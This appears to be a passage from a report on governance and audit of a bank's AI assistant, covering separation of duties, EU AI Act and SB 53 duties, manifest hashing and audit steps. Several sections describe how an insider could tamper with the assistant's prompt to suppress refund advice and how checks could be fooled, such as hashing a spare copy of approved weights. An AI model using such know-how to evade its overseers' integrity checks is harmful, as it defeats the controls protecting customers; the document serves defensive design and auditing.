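At the bank, product and platform are operating teams, and governance is mostly a risk function. But governance also writes the safety filter's rules, which is operating work, and then approves releases that contain them. It could let a weak rule through because its own staff wrote it. The simplest fix is for a risk officer to approve the filter rules, as long as that officer reports to a different manager from the person who wrote them.

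In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of an advanced model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it, and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. They judge governance audits to be the cheapest and least disruptive, with results that stay valid longest because decision rights change less often than models do. These ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, but governance audits suit the bank, which already has an internal audit department and few people who could examine a model.

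Critics object that each added line of defense is further from the work. A product engineer knows why a sentence is in the prompt, the risk officer knows what the engineer wrote on the approval form, and the auditor may know only that the form exists. The engineer may also take less care, knowing that two more groups are supposed to catch mistakes.

Some of that distance is useful. Thompson says overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, but that these needs can conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from colleagues who have become friends. An auditor who eats lunch with the product team every day will know more about the admin page, but may find it harder to report its flaws.

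The bank's auditors can learn more without joining the team if they read the monitor's results and the approved prompts themselves instead of relying on summaries. Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Under this arrangement, the bank's auditors could get help from someone who understands tool definitions without hiring from the team they examine.

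The engineer will be more careful only if the product team has to answer for its own faults, even when the risk officer and the auditor also missed them. The critics are right about companies where the risk and audit reviewers only collect forms. Those companies would do better to spend the money on a second engineer to read each change.

### When the accountable person is the attacker

An accountable person with the power to stop releases may also be well placed to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can pass off unusual access as a business need, and cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as cases of concentrated power without accountability. These cases are evidence that executives sometimes defeat internal checks, but none involved changing an AI model, so they are not evidence that such tampering is common. Junior engineers are also a risk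 because they work directly on models and attract less attention than executives.

Suppose the bank's head of customer service has to cut spending on refunds and wants the assistant to stop telling customers they can claim them. He holds no signing key for any component, and his authority to stop the assistant or restore its approved version doesn't let him write new text. But several of his other powers could help him get this change made.

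- He names a substitute when an approver doesn't answer, so he could replace a stubborn risk officer with a compliant one. The chief risk officer should choose governance's substitutes in advance.
- He signs the layout, so he could give control of the prompt to his own staff. Any change to the layout should need signatures from two of three senior managers, of whom he isn't one.
- He plants test changes, so he could slip in a real one and call it a drill if somebody noticed. Internal audit should hold a written description of each drill before it begins, and treat anything else as an incident.
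- He answers testers' objections, so he could overrule a tester who noticed that the refund advice had disappeared. Internal audit should receive a copy of every objection and his reply.

The three signatures on the manifest also protect against him only if the signers can refuse to sign. If he controlled all three signers' bonuses, he could get their signatures without persuading them. At a minimum, he should not control the risk officer's pay or promotion, and the risk officer should be able to go to the board's risk committee without his permission.

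These limits are easiest to get around in an emergency, because everybody expects shortcuts. Emergency edits already need two people from different teams, and he shouldn't be one of them. Internal audit should send the board a list of all overrides and the reasons given for them, without showing it to him first. One override during an outage is normal, but five in a month that all concern refunds would need an explanation.

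The chief executive is harder to restrain because the head of customer service and the chief risk officer may both owe their jobs to that person. Only the board can dismiss a chief executive, so internal audit has to be able to reach the board directly. Gomez and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. A founder who also controls the board could override every limit described here.

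Evidence held outside the company makes such tampering harder to hide. Every hour, the bank should send its outside auditor a hash of that day's approval and override log. The hash reveals nothing about customers but would expose any later removal of an entry. If the bank sent it only each evening, an entry removed earlier that day would leave no such trace.

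## What laws and standards require, and how to audit the arrangement

The bank chooses to send its outside auditor an hourly hash. Laws and standards on AI are more general. Some require a company to protect its system against unauthorised change, some require it to say who inside the company is responsible, and others divide duties between companies. A bank could meet all these requirements and still have teams that each assume another is checking the prompt.

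### Which rules apply, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes all three requirements, but mostly on companies that provide high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only freezes cards and answers questions about fees, but it probably would be if it assessed loan applications.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

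The table also includes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models.

| Rule | Main demand | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against unauthorised change | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Named responsibility inside the company | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates |
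| AI Act, Article 25 | Division of duties between companies | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Protection of the model | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, commitment 8 | Named responsibility inside the company | Developers that sign the Code | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
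| California's SB 53 | Protection of unreleased weights | Large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |

### Protection against unauthorised change

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, which gives the wording from before the July amendment, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or system prompts, so each provider has to work out which checks the duty implies.

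This wording fits an outside attacker better than the product engineer who changed the date-of-birth rule, because the engineer worked for the bank and used an admin page as intended. Another paragraph of Article 15 calls for technical and organisational measures against errors and faults, and a regulator might decide that this covers a careless edit. But the platform team would have trouble using Article 15 to argue for access to the product team's database.

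Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Because the duty concerns the model, it does little to protect the prompts and tools that a customer such as the bank adds later.

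SB 53 comes closer to addressing the threats that worry Banerjee and Aarne. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. That would include tampering by an executive before launch. The requirement wouldn't apply to the bank, which isn't a frontier developer and uses weights that anyone can download.

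The UK has so far relied on a voluntary code for the cyber security of AI, so the bank can ignore it without breaking the law. *Government response on cyber security for AI* says the code will inform a global standard.

### Named responsibility inside a company

Of these rules, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* comes closest to requiring what the bank has built. The provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, documented in policies and procedures, with at least 13 parts. These include procedures for managing modifications, record-keeping, and an accountability framework that sets out management's and other staff's responsibilities for all the parts. A provider therefore has to write down who is responsible for managing changes.

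The framework doesn't have to make one person responsible for the whole system or give that person the power to stop a release. A framework that assigned prompt changes to the product team and weight changes to the platform team might satisfy the article, even if nobody checked that the running combination of prompt and weights matched the approved one.

Financial institutions also get an exemption, because following the EU's financial-services rules on internal governance counts as meeting most of Article 17, including the accountability framework. They have separate duties only for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. This saves them from writing the same policies twice, but their accountability for a high-risk AI system may then depend on rules written for banking in general. Those rules can require a responsible executive without requiring that anyone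 be assigned ownership of the chat template.

The draft European standard prEN 18286 turns Article 17 into controls an auditor can check, including controls on roles and responsibilities, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Once the EU formally recognises the final version, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has also written a *Quality management system guideline*, which gives the accountability framework about seven pages, compared with two for resource management.

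The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by 13 independent experts, to help developers comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing their processes for managing that risk, and must report the results to their board or an equivalent body. They can choose an internal or external team to do the assessment.

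*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a policy that the research organisation METR drafted for an imaginary developer, follows the Code and, to a lesser extent, SB 53. It has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Treating resources separately is sensible, because a manager who is responsible for a check but has no budget for it probably won't get it done.

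Commitment 8 wouldn't help the bank directly, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits its safety chapter to providers of models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems built on them. The bank could still adopt the idea by giving its board a yearly assessment of whether the integrity checks work.

### Duties between companies

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* determines which company counts as the provider when several have worked on a system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a lender that rents a general chatbot and uses it to score loan applicants takes on the provider's duties, even if it has never had access to the weights.

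The original provider must then cooperate. Since the July 2026 amendment, this expressly includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A lender should therefore check the chatbot's terms for such a clause before building on it, because the clause could leave the lender with all the duties but without the original provider's documentation.

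Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the list of parts. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the models under an open-source licence. The publisher of a model with a million downloads is unlikely to sign an agreement with every lender that uses it, so it will probably have to rely mostly on standard terms. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

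If the bank's assistant became high-risk, the bank could use this agreement to close a gap in its manifest. It could require its safety filter supplier to send the hash of each new version before it goes live, and to say what changed.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act suggest. The bank's chain, with a downloaded model and perhaps a purchased filter, is an example.

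Voluntary frameworks also divide work by type of company. The AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) distinguish companies that develop models from those that provide orchestration or applications, and each company is to audit the parts in its own scope.

Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, divides companies into model creators and model consumers. One control, Model and Data Integrity Management, protects the data, models and code used to produce a model. *Controls* assigns it to creators and to consumers that store models. The bank stores its model, so the control applies to the bank. It doesn't apply to a company that rents its model, although anyone with access to that company's prompt could still tamper with its assistant.

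The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires senior management to assign roles and authority for AI within the organisation. It separately covers how the organisation shares responsibilities with suppliers and customers.

| Framework | How it divides the work | Where the bank fits | What it specifies for teams inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Model, orchestration and application providers | Application provider, and perhaps model provider if it fine-tunes | An owner for each audit finding |
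| Secure AI Framework | Model creators and model consumers | Consumer that stores a model | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, its suppliers and its customers | The organisation | Management must assign roles, but decides what they are |

The AI Controls Matrix makes "the application provider" responsible for checking the system prompt, but that term fits the bank's product, platform and governance teams equally well. A public framework can't specify a company's teams, because every company organises them differently, so the bank has to divide the work among them itself, for instance with a responsibility chart.

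The Matrix is more useful to an auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) include checks that developers sign model files and validate them before deployment, that approvals depend on people's roles and are recorded, that someone can detect unauthorised configuration changes, and that the development policy names an accountable official. These guidelines are for companies that develop models, but the bank's auditors could apply the same checks to a prompt.

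### Auditing a live system

Two auditors could probably test the bank's arrangement in three days. They should come from internal audit, but because internal audit runs the manifest store and the logs, an outside auditor has to inspect those.

The auditors choose one live system and give the teams no time to prepare. They shouldn't choose it from the official inventory, which would leave out any system that nobody registered. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to compare a developer's inventory with its training logs and deployment records. At the bank, the bills for GPU time would also show what is running. If a live system is missing from the inventory, the auditors report that as a finding.

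Next they ask for the system's manifest and note how long it takes to arrive. The nightly monitor is supposed to compare the system with the manifest, so somebody should be able to produce it in minutes. If three people spend two days looking for it, the monitor has either been using something else for the comparison or not making one at all.

The auditors then hash every component with their own program, using files taken from the live servers. They shouldn't accept the monitor's figures, since they are testing the monitor too. They should also hash the fixed instructions as the model receives them and any loaded files that the manifest doesn't list.

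Gomez and colleagues also suggest comparing the model that went through safety evaluation with the one in production. The bank should do this for the whole manifest. Suppose the testers tested the system with prompt P207, but the three teams then signed a manifest containing P208, and customers get P208. The running system would match the approved one even though nobody had tested it.

After that, the auditors trace three recent changes back to their approvals. They have to choose the changes from the database and deployment logs, because a sample from the approval record would leave out any change made without approval. For each change, they check that the approval contains the same hash, that the right people signed it, and that they signed before the release.

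Checking three changes is enough for a first look, but too few to be confident that changes are being approved. If 15 of the year's 150 prompt changes had no approval, a random sample of three would miss all 15 of them 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for a sample of 30. The auditors can start with three and expand to 30 if they find a problem or if the system is important enough.

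Finally, they ask somebody from each team, separately and on the same day, who can stop a release. In this invented example, the teams give different answers.

| Team | Who can stop a release? | How? | When did this last happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The risk officer | By refusing to sign | Nobody remembers |
| Platform | The head of customer service | By telephoning the engineer on duty | In March |
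| Governance | The platform engineer on duty | By pausing the release program | Never |

All three answers could be true, since different people can stop a release at different stages. But the head of customer service is the accountable person, and only the platform team named him. His method also depends on an engineer answering his call and following his instructions. Governance expects an engineer to stop a bad release, but the engineer may be waiting to hear from governance. The auditors should check the release program's settings to see whose refusal blocks a release, then have that person refuse one.

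### Signs of an arrangement that exists only on paper

A company can have good documents but poor controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but did not patch known vulnerabilities that attackers then exploited. They also cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. The auditors therefore need evidence of what people did as well as the written policy.

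| Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The current manifest | It is older than the latest change to the live prompt |
| List of accounts that can write to the live system | It includes people who have changed teams or left |
| Approval record | Approvals arrive seconds after the request, or after the release |
| Log of blocked releases and overrides | Nobody has ever blocked a release, or every override gives the same reason |
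| Monitor results and drill reports | There are gaps in the results, or nobody has run a drill |
| Records of past incidents | Routine deletion removed the conversations before anyone could investigate |
| The accountable person's written authority | The person has never used it and doesn't know where it is |

None of these signs is conclusive. A gate may never have blocked anything because everyone follows the rules. A recent drill would help settle this, because a working gate would at least have blocked the test changes. Auditors can also use a test that Gomez and colleagues suggest, which is to look for documented cases in which a company's safety framework halted or materially changed a development or deployment decision. Such evidence is hard to invent afterwards. If the bank has approved 150 prompt changes and never sent one back, the approvers are probably not reading them.

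Each audit finding needs an owner and a deadline. The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to assign every finding to a person or team and to check afterwards that the remedy worked. If a finding is about a gap between teams, its owner should be a person rather than a team.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

The bank already has auditors, but many frontier developers would have to set up an audit function. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of these companies yet cover the organisation's own controls as well as particular technical claims. Their proposal is meant to fill that gap. It draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, but it hasn't been tried in the form they describe.

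The most obvious objection is the amount of work audits take. Their example audit plan allows 100 days to audit an evaluation of dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 days for the safety classifiers and 80 days for incident response, a total of 280 days. The teams being audited also have to spend time on interviews and documents. Checking a manifest is far less work, because a computer does most of it and the auditors don't have to judge how dangerous the model is.

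More frequent audits cost more, but findings from yearly audits can go out of date. Gomez and colleagues regard yearly audits as the baseline and suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, after an incident or major change. Automated checks could run continuously, but the tools need auditing too. The bank can sensibly combine these approaches, with its monitor checking versions every hour and the auditors returning once a year to ask who can stop a release.

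How much access to give auditors is harder to settle. Policies and organisation charts can show an auditor only what a company intends to do. With the weights and logs, the auditor can test the controls, but could also leak or steal those files. Gomez and colleagues recommend giving different auditors different levels of access. Those who need the most sensitive files would examine them in a "clean room" that prevents copying. If a company refuses even this, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

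Employees may also be reluctant to criticise their employer, and outsiders may not believe employees who report finding nothing wrong. An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to learn how the company works and may want to sell the company other services. The choice needn't be permanent. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then shared the work with outside specialists, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

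### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, because someone who checks only one part can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. The bank's platform team made this mistake when it took matching weights as evidence that the assistant was unchanged.

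Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first and lowest, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

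They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The bank would therefore put the manifest's hash in the audit report. The auditors' conclusion about that version would then expire when the next manifest came out, perhaps within days, while their conclusions about authority would stand until somebody reorganised the teams.

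Brundage and colleagues take the objection about cost seriously because there are too few qualified auditors, and training more of them quickly could lower the quality. They hope insurers and government buyers will create demand by asking for audits. This could work for companies that sell to governments, but a buyer that only wants to see a certificate will encourage companies to choose the cheapest audit that provides one. Some companies already treat software signing as this kind of formality.

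An auditor's independence is in doubt because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports that nobody can stop a release may not get next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, so they evidently don't think these safeguards are enough.

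The access objection is weaker for integrity than for most of what an outside auditor would examine. To confirm that a company is running the weights it tested, the auditor can hash both copies on the company's own machines and take away only the two hashes, which reveal nothing about the model. This would catch a careless mistake, but a dishonest company could hash a spare copy of the approved weights instead of the ones it is running. Detecting that would take the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues say isn't yet feasible.
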